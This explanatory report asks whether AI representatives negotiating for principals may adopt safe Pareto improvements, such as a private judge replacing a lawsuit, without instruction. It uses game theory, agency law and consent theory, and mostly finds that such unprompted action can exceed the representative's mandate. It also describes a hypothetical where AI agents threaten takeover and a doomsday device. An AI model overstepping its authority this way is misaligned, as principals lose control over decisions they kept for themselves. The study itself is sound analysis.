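# May AI representatives adopt safe Pareto improvements without their principals' instruction?

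## Delegated bargaining and safe Pareto improvements

An AI system can bargain for a person, firm or state, as lawyers, brokers and ambassadors have long done. This report calls the AI system the *representative* and the party it bargains for the *principal*. Suppose two manufacturers quarrel over a patent, and each has told its representative to get the best terms it can. The talks have stalled, and each representative is about to start a lawsuit that will cost its company three million dollars in fees, whoever wins. One of them then finds that both companies could instead put the same claims to a retired judge and bind themselves to accept the verdict. The judge would apply the same law to the same evidence within a month, for a small fee. If the judge decides as the court would have, the same company wins, and each company saves nearly all of its three million dollars. May the representative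 make this deal when neither company has ever mentioned private judges?

The lawsuit in this story is a *conflict outcome*, the costly result of the two sides making incompatible demands. *Default play* is how the representatives would have bargained if nobody had thought of an alternative. Using the retired judge is a *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves every principal at least as well off as default play would have. Economists call a change that makes nobody worse off a "Pareto improvement", and this one is "safe" because that holds whatever default play would have been. In the original theory, the principals order the change. Whether a representative may make it without instruction depends on details of that theory.

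Caspar Oesterheld proposed the earliest form of safe Pareto improvements in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Oesterheld was working at the Center at the time. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" for the idea in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, independently considered something similar. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed the general and rigorous version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, a conference paper that grew into a journal article of the same title (2022).

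### The Demand Game

In game theory, a *game* consists of players, the actions open to each, and a number, called a *payoff*, for each player under every combination of actions. A player's payoff is higher for outcomes the player likes better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example has two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, with a desert between them that turns out to hold oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and each can do so with or without an army. Two armed demands mean a devastating war. A country that arms but refrains gives up the desert and can still defend its own territory, while an unarmed country beside an armed one lies open to invasion. If neither arms, rival demands lead to no war at all. The payoffs below come from the full-length text that Oesterheld and Conitzer dated December 2021, with Aliceland's payoff first in each cell. (The shorter conference paper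 sets war at −5 for each side and otherwise has the same numbers.)

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones here, so a sensible player arms, which leaves only the four cells at the top left. Neither armed action dominates the other. Aliceland does best to demand if Bobbesia refrains, for a payoff of 2, and to refrain if Bobbesia demands, for a payoff of 0 instead of the −3 from war. The game therefore has two stable results, called *Nash equilibria*, in which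 neither country can gain by changing its own action alone. In each, one country demands and the other gives way, and each country prefers the one in which it demands.

The problem of which equilibrium the players will reach is called *equilibrium selection*. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call it "unsolved and probably unsolvable". Because of it, war remains possible when the two parliaments hand the decision to expert commissions, led by Alice and Bob, and tell them to make whatever demands they think best. Even if both are brilliant strategists, Alice may play for the equilibrium that favours Aliceland while Bob plays for the one that favours Bobbesia, in which case both demand and war breaks out. In a third, symmetric equilibrium, each side demands with probability 1/4, so war breaks out with probability 1/16.

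Whether the parliaments can simply order their commissions to keep the peace depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Everyone knows that default play ends in mutual defection, so both principals gain from the instruction "cooperate if the other side's instruction is identical to this one, otherwise defect". In the Demand Game, nobody knows how default play ends. A parliament that expects Alice to win the desert, a payoff of 2, has no reason to sign a treaty under which both sides refrain and get 1 each. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) gives a starker case, in which two countries each believe they are likely to get a payoff of 5 from the default game. No single outcome could satisfy both, because no combination of strategies gives both more than 3.5.

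Without any forecast, the parliaments can change the game that they hand over. They tell Alice and Bob to choose only between the two unarmed actions, and to score a pair of unarmed demands at −3 each, as if it were war.

| Outcome under default play | Its payoffs | Outcome in the modified game | As the representatives score it | As the principals value it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, armed (war) | −3, −3 | Both demand, unarmed | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
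| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob now face the same choice as before, with the options relabeled. If they would have blundered into war, they now end up in a quarrel without armies, which does the countries negligible harm by comparison. The parliaments' gain depends on what Alice and Bob would have done. If war was certain, each country's payoff rises from −3 to 1. Under the symmetric equilibrium, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If one side was always going to back down, the payoffs stay the same.

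The artificial score of −3 is essential because the representatives will only bargain as they would have by default if they treat the harmless clash as being as bad as war. Suppose Alice and Bob scored the clash at its true value of 1. Demanding would then score 1 or 2 and refraining 0 or 1, so both would always demand and both countries would always receive 1. A country that would have won the desert under default play would be worse off.

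Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, since an armed Bobbesia would get a payoff of 5 against an unarmed Aliceland. Oesterheld and Conitzer model this with *program games*, in which each principal submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. Here both could submit the program "if the other program is the same as this one, play the modified game; otherwise demand while armed". Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals can sustain any SPI as an equilibrium, in which neither gains by submitting a different program, provided default play gives each at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

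### The definition and its assumptions

For the formal definition, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ a modified game, which uses some or all of the same actions and may give the representatives different payoffs to pursue. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that results when the representatives play Γ. The principals may have no idea what Π(Γ) is. Let **u** stand for the principals' real payoffs. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

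**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for each principal separately. The SPI is *strict* if, in addition, at least one principal has some chance of doing better than under Γ.

Oesterheld and Conitzer require a safe Pareto improvement to leave every principal at least as well off with certainty, rather than on average. To compare averages, the principals would have to assign probabilities to the ways their representatives might resolve a difficult game, but they delegated the game because they could not or would not analyse it.

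If nobody can predict how the representatives will play either game, proving that one outcome will be at least as good as the other requires some link between the two games. Oesterheld and Conitzer provide this link with two assumptions about the representatives. The *dominance* assumption is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action from the game does not change what they do. The *isomorphism* assumption is that, once the dominated actions are removed, representatives play isomorphic games in corresponding ways. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions turns one into the other, except for a rescaling of each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant).

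In the Demand Game, the dominance assumption implies that Alice and Bob play the original game as if the unarmed actions did not exist. This reduced game is isomorphic to the modified game, with "demand, armed" matched to "demand, unarmed" and "refrain, armed" to "refrain, unarmed". By the isomorphism assumption, each possible outcome of the original game therefore corresponds to a known outcome of the modified game, which the table above shows is no worse for either country. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, a modified game is an SPI exactly when some such matching of outcomes holds and never leaves a principal worse off.

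To show that the two assumptions are at least consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book with one page for every game that has no dominated actions, except that isomorphic games share a page. Faced with a new game, the representative strikes out the dominated actions, finds the page for the game that remains, and takes the action printed there. The two representatives' books may list conflicting actions, so war is still possible, but a representative using such a book will treat the desert with armies and the desert without armies as the same problem.

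Real players may not play isomorphic games in the same way. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and labels affect what stands out. "Army" and "head of state" are very different labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, in which case the isomorphism assumption either does not apply or applies only if the context is translated too. They then leave context out of their model. This is reasonable for a theorem, but it leaves open whether a given representative would bargain in the same way over a make-believe disaster as over a real one, and the guarantee depends on that.

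Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in most games the dominance assumption is plausible only if the representatives cannot make credible commitments of their own, hand the game to sub-representatives, or play it repeatedly.

"Safe" means that an SPI leaves each principal at least as well off as default play would in every outcome, which is stricter than being better on average. Suppose default play gives one principal 4 and the other 0, with a coin toss deciding which, so that each can expect 2. An arrangement that always gives both of them 3 looks clearly better beforehand, and most people would accept it. It is not an SPI, because the principal that would have won the toss gets 3 instead of 4. Insisting on safety therefore rules out some good bargains. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in a game of this shape, no SPI reaches an average of 3 each, even when the principals can coordinate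 perfectly.

Safety also does not make the result fair. If Aliceland was going to lose the desert under default play, it loses the desert under the SPI. Several SPIs may exist that favour different principals, which creates a selection problem. An SPI also need not be the best change available to anyone. Oesterheld has pointed out that a modified game that is better for everyone than the original may still be worse for some principal than a third game that nobody has considered. DiGiovanni restates this point formally in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026.

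### Surrogate goals and renegotiation

In the Demand Game both parliaments have to change their instructions, but some SPIs need a change on one side only. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two players each deploy a robot, and the robots share a resource. The second robot tightly controls access to the resource because the first is tempted to steal, and the controls slow both of them down. If the first player commits her robot not to steal, the controls become unnecessary and both players gain. However, the robots must also settle which of two projects to work on, and the players' preferences differ. A robot that has given up stealing might push harder or less hard for its owner's preferred project, so the first player also gives her robot an adjusted set of payoffs that keeps the dispute about projects exactly as it was.

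A *surrogate goal* applies the same principle to threats. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a company unless the company's representative concedes. If the representative refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival loses $100 and the company's reputation suffers. If the representative also has the goal that the rival not burn money, and defends this goal as firmly as the company's reputation, the rival can threaten to burn the $100 instead. The representative gives in to this threat exactly as often as it would have given in to the other, so the rival gains as much from making it. But if the representative refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival loses $100 and the company is unharmed.

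The rival needs a reason to switch to the harmless threat. DiGiovanni provides one by having the representative give that threat slightly more weight than its cost would justify. For example, the representative might respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $101 on hostile advertisements. The rival then gets the same pressure for a dollar less, and the company's only loss is a very small rise in what the rival may demand. The representative does not need a new desire for this, only a policy of conceding to the harmless threat at the right rate. A surrogate goal is therefore as much a matter of how the representative bargains as of what it wants.

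In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes an agent called Alice who fears death threats and so gives herself a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the aversion does not interfere with her ordinary affairs, but an extortionist can now threaten to make one instead of threatening her life. Baumann notes that the extortionist must believe the aversion is real; if he thinks it is a ruse, he will threaten her life as before. He should also find the new threat about as attractive as the old one. If it is less attractive, he may punish her for adopting the surrogate goal, and if it is more attractive, she will face more extortion. Alice may still hand over her money, because a surrogate goal makes carried-out threats harmless but does not stop threats from being made.

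*Renegotiation* doesn't change either side's goals. The two sides bargain exactly as they otherwise would, and if the bargaining ends in conflict, they replace the conflict with something less bad, provided both had committed to do so. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI agents are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. If they cannot agree, each will try to seize control. Agent A plans to demand a 50% share of the successor's values no matter what. Agent B plans to demand 80% and to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so without renegotiation, B sets off the device.

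Under renegotiation, each agent submits a program with an extra clause. If the other side's program has no such clause, the agent's program does what it would have done without it. If both programs have the clause, each still makes its original demand, 50% or 80%, and proposes a substitute outcome only after the demands have clashed. Here the substitute is that both attempt a takeover without any doomsday device, and it takes effect if the two proposals match. A struggle for control is still a terrible result, but it is better for both than the device, and neither agent has to lower its demand to get it.

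The retired judge in the patent dispute belongs to this family. So does what DiGiovanni calls simulated conflict, in which the parties abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Renegotiation requires less than a surrogate goal does, because nobody has to instil a new concern in a representative or convince an extortionist that the concern is sincere. But the two proposals must match and the demands must stay the same, and a side that expects failed bargaining to do less damage may be tempted to ask for more.

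### Who gives the instruction

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the principals make every decision about the SPI. The parliaments pick the modified game and order their commissions to play it. A contract, or something like one, binds each commission to its instructions, and each commission can see the other's instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the representative "has no conflicting incentives". Economists who study principals and agents mostly ask how to use restrictions or payment schemes to control an agent that has preferences of its own, and the model leaves that problem out. If a representative has only the ordinary instruction to play as well as it can, it cannot make further commitments or delegate again.

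The patent case differs from this model in several ways. The companies gave only the ordinary instruction. No contract requires either representative to accept a private verdict, and the other company's representative has no instruction it can look up to check that the offer is good. The representative may want to serve the companies' interests, or it may merely find lawsuits tedious to conduct. Its motive does not matter in the original model, because there the principal has already decided.

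The mathematics also depends on the ban on further commitments. The dominance assumption requires the ban in most games, and the proof for the Demand Game relies on that assumption. A representative that concludes an SPI on its own makes the sort of commitment that the model rules out. If representatives can do this, the meaning of default play becomes less clear, since what they "would otherwise have done" may include any private deal they can strike. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorems do not cover an unprompted SPI, so they leave open whether it is safe.

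DiGiovanni uses a wider definition that comes closer. Let **p** be the programs, or conditional plans, that the parties would have followed, and let **f** be a way of transforming them. Then **f** is an SPI if, for every **p** in the range under consideration, following **f**(**p**) leaves all parties at least as well off as following **p**. This definition does not depend on who applies **f**. A transformation that a representative applies on its own initiative can therefore qualify as an SPI because of its effect on payoffs, whether or not the representative had any right to apply it.

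Representatives may be more likely than their principals to find safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Using only the two assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that deciding whether a game has a non-trivial SPI is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for all large games. The task becomes easy if the parties can invent token actions and agree on what each result will stand for, and if they know which outcomes default play might produce. In either case, someone has to analyse the game in detail, which is work that principals delegate to avoid. In the original model, however, a representative that notices an SPI has no authority to adopt it.

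## The argument that no principal could object

The simplest case for unprompted adoption is that it gives nobody anything to complain about:

1. An SPI leaves every principal at least as well off as default play, whatever default play would have been.
2. The payoffs in the game capture everything that each principal cares about.
3. A representative may do whatever its principal has no reason to object to.
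4. The SPI harms nobody outside the game.

Therefore, a representative may adopt an SPI that its principal never asked for.

This is a reconstruction, not any one author's argument. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove premise 1 for SPIs that principals instruct their representatives to use, given two assumptions about how representatives play. Their definition of an SPI counts only the players' payoffs, so anyone who uses it to decide what a representative may do also assumes premises 2 and 4. Oesterheld and Conitzer never assert premise 3. The philosopher Enoch (2017) comes closest to defending it in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, which argues that an act can sometimes be permissible because the person would have agreed to it.

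### Better in every case

Many agreements that both sides welcome are better only on average, and the averages depend on what each side believes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet even though one of them will get no cake.

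Alice and Bob would not both favour this bet if they held the same belief about the cake. If they both put the probability of a red cake at *p*, Alice expects 30*p* and Bob expects 30(1 − *p*). Alice expects more than 20 only if *p* is above 2/3, and Bob only if *p* is below 1/3. Critch and Russell don't object to the bet. They conclude that an agent serving principals with different beliefs must gradually favour whichever principal's predictions come true, or some other policy will look better to both.

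The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin was less willing to count such agreements. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some think their way of life is backward, and expect the bridge to end it by bringing in many foreign goods and people. The rest love that way of life, and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity", and holds that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge should give the agreement no weight, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates the phrase with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

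Even a shared forecast can be wrong in a way that neither side could detect. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, look at it privately, and put it back. Anyone who draws a white ball will assume that the other person probably drew a black one, so the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both people report this, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two. If they were instead offered a deal that paid both if the number was odd and charged both if it was even, each would accept on the same forecast, and both would lose money.

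An SPI does not depend on forecasts of who will win. Even if Aliceland and Bobbesia are both certain of getting the desert, neither is worse off if an unarmed quarrel replaces a war. Because an SPI must be at least as good in every case, it rules out complaints in hindsight as well as beforehand. Whoever goes without cake can complain that the robot should have cut it in half, but a company that loses before the retired judge has no such complaint, because it would have lost in court too and paid three million dollars more.

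Mongin argues that spurious unanimity can arise without any uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" support it because they want the destruction, and they put up with the comfort, while "sentimentalists" do the reverse. Two companies could likewise agree on a private judge although one likes the secrecy and the other only tolerates it. But Mongin is concerned with an observer judging what is best for a whole society. A representative serves only one principal, and can act on that principal's reasons even if the other company's are the opposite. This objection therefore does not defeat Premise 1, although the premise still requires the representatives to carry out the change exactly, which language models may fail to do.

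### What the payoffs leave out

Suppose the founder of one of the companies in the patent dispute has publicly sworn to take anyone who copies her invention to court. She may accept that a private judge would reach the same verdict for less money and still object, because she wants to keep her word. Enoch discusses a similar case, in which a patient is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids her to accept a blood transfusion. The patient can admit that she would be better off alive and still refuse, because the rule she follows isn't about what is good for her. Likewise, pointing out the savings doesn't answer the founder's objection.

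Another company might want the lawsuit because other firms are watching. Suppose two of them are thinking of copying the same patent, each would cost the company two million dollars by doing so, and seeing an expensive court battle would deter both. The lawsuit would cost three million dollars and prevent four million in losses. Using the private judge would cost almost nothing but wouldn't deter either firm, so the "improvement" would leave the company about a million dollars worse off.

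A principal may also care about how much its rival loses. In the Demand Game, suppose that Aliceland values each outcome at its own payoff minus *k* times Bobbesia's. War gives each country −3, so it is worth −3 + 3*k* to Aliceland. The unarmed clash gives each country 1, so it is worth 1 − *k*. Aliceland therefore prefers war if *k* is greater than 1, that is, if it cares more about lowering Bobbesia's payoff than about raising its own. Few principals are that spiteful, but if war left Bobbesia at −7 instead, any *k* above 1/2 would be enough.

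Some principals may be unable to rank the two outcomes. The founder might find a public verdict and a cheaper private one so different that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. One sign of this is that saving her another thousand dollars would not make the private verdict better for her. The private verdict is then "not worse" for her, but it is not "at least as good", which is what an SPI requires. Hedden points out in *Parity and Pareto* that many famous authors use the two phrases interchangeably when they state the Pareto principle. He also shows that rankings can form a cycle if a change counts as better overall whenever it is better for one person and merely "not worse" for the others. A representative makes the same mistake if it reasons that it may adopt a change because its principal can't call it worse.

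A defender of the argument can reply that the payoffs were always meant to include such wishes. If the founder cares about keeping her word, her payoff from the private verdict is lower, and the change is not an SPI. The reply is correct, and it makes premise 2 true by definition. But the representative then has to know its principal's actual payoffs to tell whether a change is an SPI. In the original model this is easy, because the principals choose the modified game and know what they want. A representative acting unprompted has only its instructions, and the founder may have said "get the best terms you can" without mentioning her promise because she assumed the alternative was a court.

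A representative acting without instruction therefore has to forecast what its principal would mind, even though Oesterheld and Conitzer remove the need to forecast how the representatives will play. If it is 95% sure that the founder doesn't care about her promise, then it is only 95% sure that the private judge is an SPI. It would be relying on a probability, as people do in the agreements SPIs were meant to improve on.

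The representative can reduce the doubt by searching for public promises and for other firms that might be watching, and by working out how strong a hidden wish would have to be to matter. In the symmetrical Demand Game, Aliceland would have to care more about hurting Bobbesia than about helping itself, which a representative could usually rule out. In the patent case, being seen to fight would have to be worth about three million dollars, which is harder to rule out for a large company with many patents. There may be no such figure for a promise, since the founder may be unwilling to put a price on it. The representative could also ask its principal, but then it would no longer be acting unprompted.

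### Better for the principal, but whose decision?

Even if the representative knows that its principal would be better off by the principal's own standards, it doesn't follow that the representative may decide for the principal. Mongin makes a related distinction between preferring something and deciding on it. Voters with strategic reasons can unanimously elect a president whom some of them like least. Conversely, someone may prefer an option for years and never choose it. So knowing what a principal prefers doesn't establish that the principal has made a decision or has let anyone else make it.

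The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that respecting everyone's preferences can conflict with letting people decide for themselves. He illustrates the conflict with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either a man called the Prude reads it, a man called the Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

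| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Prude | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
| The Lewd | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The Prude would hate reading the book, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt the Lewd. The Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making the Prude read it even more. Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Then the Prude can choose that nobody reads the book rather than read it himself, and the Lewd can choose to read it rather than have nobody read it. But both men prefer the Prude reading it to the Lewd reading it. So whichever outcome society picks, another is better. The Prude reading it is better than the Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than the Prude reading it.

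Sen's theorem is that no rule for making social choices can work for every set of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

If the two men decide for themselves, the Lewd reads the book and the Prude does not. Their representatives could please both men by binding the Prude to read it and the Lewd not to. This would be an SPI, like mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because everyone knows how default play would end. Yet most people would say that the Prude's representative had no right to commit him to reading a novel that disgusts him.

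Critics of Sen have answered that he misdescribes liberty. They argue that the Prude's right is a power to choose what he reads, and that he can trade it away like anything else he owns. If the two men sign the contract themselves, nobody's liberty suffers. This is a good defence of the contract, but it depends on the men making the contract themselves, so it does not cover a representative that trades away the Prude's right without asking him.

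Reading is a more personal matter than patent litigation, which the companies have already delegated to their representatives. Each representative may start a lawsuit costing three million dollars without asking anyone. Alice has been told to make whatever demands she thinks best, even though they may lead Aliceland into a war. It would be strange if she could choose a war but not a harmless substitute for one. This is a serious argument for letting representatives adopt safe Pareto improvements without instruction. However, Aliceland's parliament asked Alice only to choose a move in the existing game. Whether she may also choose a different game depends on the terms of the delegation and, in some cases, on the law.

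Where the terms don't address a case, a representative might appeal to what its principal would have said. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent*. John Rawls defended principles of justice as the ones that people would agree to under fair conditions, and Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Enoch explains that the objection has force because consent is a power, like the power to sell a house, and a power changes nothing until someone uses it.

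Hypothetical consent might also justify nothing, even where it seems to. Doctors may give a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who would have agreed to it. But she would have agreed because she wants to live, and perhaps that wish is enough to justify treating her, whether or not she would have agreed. If so, the three million dollars would be the whole justification in the patent case, and premise 3 would amount to "a representative may do whatever benefits its principal".

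Enoch answers this worry with an analogy from science. Different physical structures make different substances soluble in water, but a biologist may only need to know that a substance dissolves. Similarly, a patient might agree to a transfusion because she fears death, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctor doesn't need to know which. Her reasons bear on her own decision, but the doctor may be permitted to act because she would have agreed.

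Enoch then asks why actual consent matters, and finds two concerns behind it. One is *nonalienation*, the concern that a person's life should follow commitments they identify with. The unconscious Christian Scientist would refuse a transfusion out of a conviction at the centre of her life. Another patient would refuse only because he is afraid of needles, a fear he regards as a nuisance. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the second patient while he is unconscious, but is unsure about the first. The founder's promise is like the Christian Scientist's conviction. A company's habitual dislike of compromise may be closer to the fear of needles, and a representative would do less wrong by acting against it.

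The other concern is *sovereignty*, having the last word on one's own affairs. Enoch imagines his daughter keeping the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake. But once he insists that what he eats is his decision, she should pass the salt, even though he would have decided otherwise if he had thought about his blood pressure. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but not when it is sovereignty.

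A principal that has never mentioned private judges hasn't insisted on anything, so the salt case does not settle what its representative may do. Enoch allows that correcting an obvious slip in a composer's score might even respect her sovereignty, until she says that it was not a mistake. A representative could say that its instructions contain a similar slip, since nobody who wants the best terms wants to waste three million dollars. But replacing a public court with a private judge is a larger change than correcting a wrong note. Enoch also mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague who is away would gladly lend a book if asked, but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking. A principal could likewise have no complaint about the terms of a settlement but still fairly object to how they came about.

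Premise 3 is therefore too strong. A principal may have no reason to object to an outcome but still have a reason to object to who chose it. Enoch's defence supports the narrower claim that a representative may sometimes do what its principal would have accepted, provided the principal hasn't kept that decision for itself. Enoch also notes that consent can make a wrong less serious without making it right, and that hypothetical consent might do the same. Even when a representative shouldn't have made a deal, it has done less wrong if its principal would have welcomed the deal than if the principal would have refused it.

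### People without a representative

Premise 4 is often true. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the desert between Aliceland and Bobbesia as sparsely populated, and its few inhabitants have no commission to speak for them. A war would presumably hurt them more than anyone, so an SPI that keeps the armies at home is good for them too. Bystanders suffer in most violent conflicts, so making those conflicts less destructive usually helps them.

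Some conflicts, however, benefit bystanders. Suppose two supermarket chains both want to dominate the same town, and if their representatives fail to divide it up, each chain will cut its prices until one gives in. The price war would cost each chain ten million dollars, most of which would go to shoppers through cheaper groceries. The representatives find an SPI in which an analyst calculates which chain would have won, and the other withdraws at once. The same chain wins the town and each chain saves ten million dollars, but shoppers don't get the cheaper groceries.

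Resolving the patent dispute privately could have a similar effect. If a court finds that the patent should never have been granted, it may cancel the patent, and every manufacturer can then use the invention. A retired judge who reaches the same conclusion in private can bind only the two companies that hired him. Both get the result they would have got in court, but other manufacturers still face the patent, and their customers still pay for it.

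One remedy would be to treat outsiders as additional players and require that an SPI leave them no worse off. This would allow the disarmament of Aliceland and Bobbesia and forbid the supermarkets' deal. It would also make SPIs much rarer, because almost any change to a large dispute leaves someone worse off. And a representative that has to guess what its own principal wants will know even less about what the shoppers want. The same problem arises within principals that are firms or states, because a settlement that is good for a country as a whole may be bad for the citizens who live near the border.

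The objection that outsiders are harmed applies equally to adoption that the principals instructed. If the owners of the two chains had ordered the deal, the shoppers would have paid the same prices. But the shoppers could then have blamed the owners. If the representatives make the deal unprompted, the owners still keep the money and can truthfully say they never asked for the deal.

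## What a representative's mandate covers

Whether a company's owners asked for a deal depends on what they told their representative and how much it may read into their instructions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines an AI agent's *mandate* as its authorisation to act for someone, which that person can revoke. The paper also warns that a capable system can drift outside its mandate even when each of its decisions is individually correct. A representative could therefore exceed its mandate by adopting an SPI, even an excellent one.

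Acting "without instruction" covers at least four situations. Suppose that before the patent talks begin, the founder of one company gives its representative one of the instructions below. (Set aside for now her public promise to sue anyone who copies her.)

| Situation | What the founder tells the representative |
|---|---|
| Broad instruction | "Make whatever demands you think best for the company." |
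| Silence | "Negotiate a licence fee, and sue if the talks fail." |
| Words against purpose | "I want this over quickly and cheaply. If the talks fail, sue, and sign nothing else." |
| Prohibition | "Do not put this dispute before a private judge." |

The talks then fail, and the retired judge offers the verdict that the court would have given, for almost nothing.

### Authority and obedience

American courts often settle disputes over an agent's instructions by consulting the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the case law. Under section 2.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes it to act that way. A representative that has only calculated that a deal would be good for its principal does not meet this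 test, because the test depends on the wishes the principal has shown rather than on the principal's interests.

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints section 2.02 and uses it to divide actual authority into *express authority*, which covers what the principal directed, and *implied authority*, which covers whatever a reasonable person in the agent's position would see as "necessary or incidental" to that. Someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house.

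Section 8.09 adds two duties. An agent must act only within its actual authority, and it must comply with all of the principal's lawful instructions. These are separate from the duty of loyalty in section 8.01, which is to act for the principal's benefit, and an agent can satisfy one while breaching the other. Justice Felix Frankfurter once observed that calling a man a fiduciary, someone who owes another person loyalty, "only begins analysis". The legal scholar DeMott (2015) thinks much the same is true of calling him an agent. A representative that hires the retired judge for the company's benefit is loyal, but it may still be exceeding its authority. (The other company may be able to enforce the deal even so, under the rules on apparent authority.)

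### The retired judge under each instruction

A founder who says "make whatever demands you think best" has expressly authorised demands, and hiring a judge is not a demand. The representative therefore has to rely on implied authority. It has a decent case, because the founder left the method open and the same words would have let it spend three million dollars on a lawsuit. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's story, the parliament that gives Alice this instruction might also promise her a reward proportional to the final outcome, further evidence that it cares more about results than methods. According to Open Textbooks, a Hong Kong library of free teaching texts, an agent with instructions this broad has discretion and, if it acts reasonably, owes no damages even if the principal later repudiates what it did.

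However, the founder's broad instruction may let the representative choose what to demand but not who decides the case. In *Blanton v. Womancare* (1985), the Supreme Court of California held that hiring a lawyer to conduct a lawsuit does not by itself authorise the lawyer to commit the client to binding arbitration, because the client would lose a jury and nearly all chance of appeal. It is therefore doubtful that the founder's instruction authorises the representative to let the retired judge decide the case. The instruction much more clearly authorises an SPI that leaves the case in court, such as an agreement that neither company will pay experts to authenticate documents both know to be genuine. Lawyers routinely make such agreements without asking their clients.

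The instruction "Negotiate a licence fee, and sue if the talks fail" doesn't mention hiring a private judge. Hiring one isn't necessary either, since the representative can sue in court. Whether it is "incidental" depends on the context. If the company has always taken its licensing disputes to private judges, a reasonable agent would infer that the founder expects it to do so again. If it never has, the nearest example in Open Casebook suggests that the representative lacks authority. In that example, Paul asks Adam to buy him some rare books, and the seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign. The example follows a 2018 case in which a court held that a man's tax and estate lawyer could not agree to arbitration for him on a hospital admission form. But Adam and the lawyer both signed away rights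 that had nothing to do with their jobs, whereas settling the patent dispute is the representative's job, so the law of implied authority gives no certain answer here.

Engineers who design permissions for AI agents tend to be less willing to treat silence as permission. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, want an agent's authority to be explicit, limited and open to audit. They propose limiting what an agent can touch instead of listing everything it may do, because agents come up with actions nobody anticipated. One of their examples is an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. The founder could similarly cap the representative's spending at $50,000 and require it to get approval before giving up an appeal. The retired judge's fee would fall under the cap, but the company could not appeal against the verdict, so the representative would have to ask the founder.

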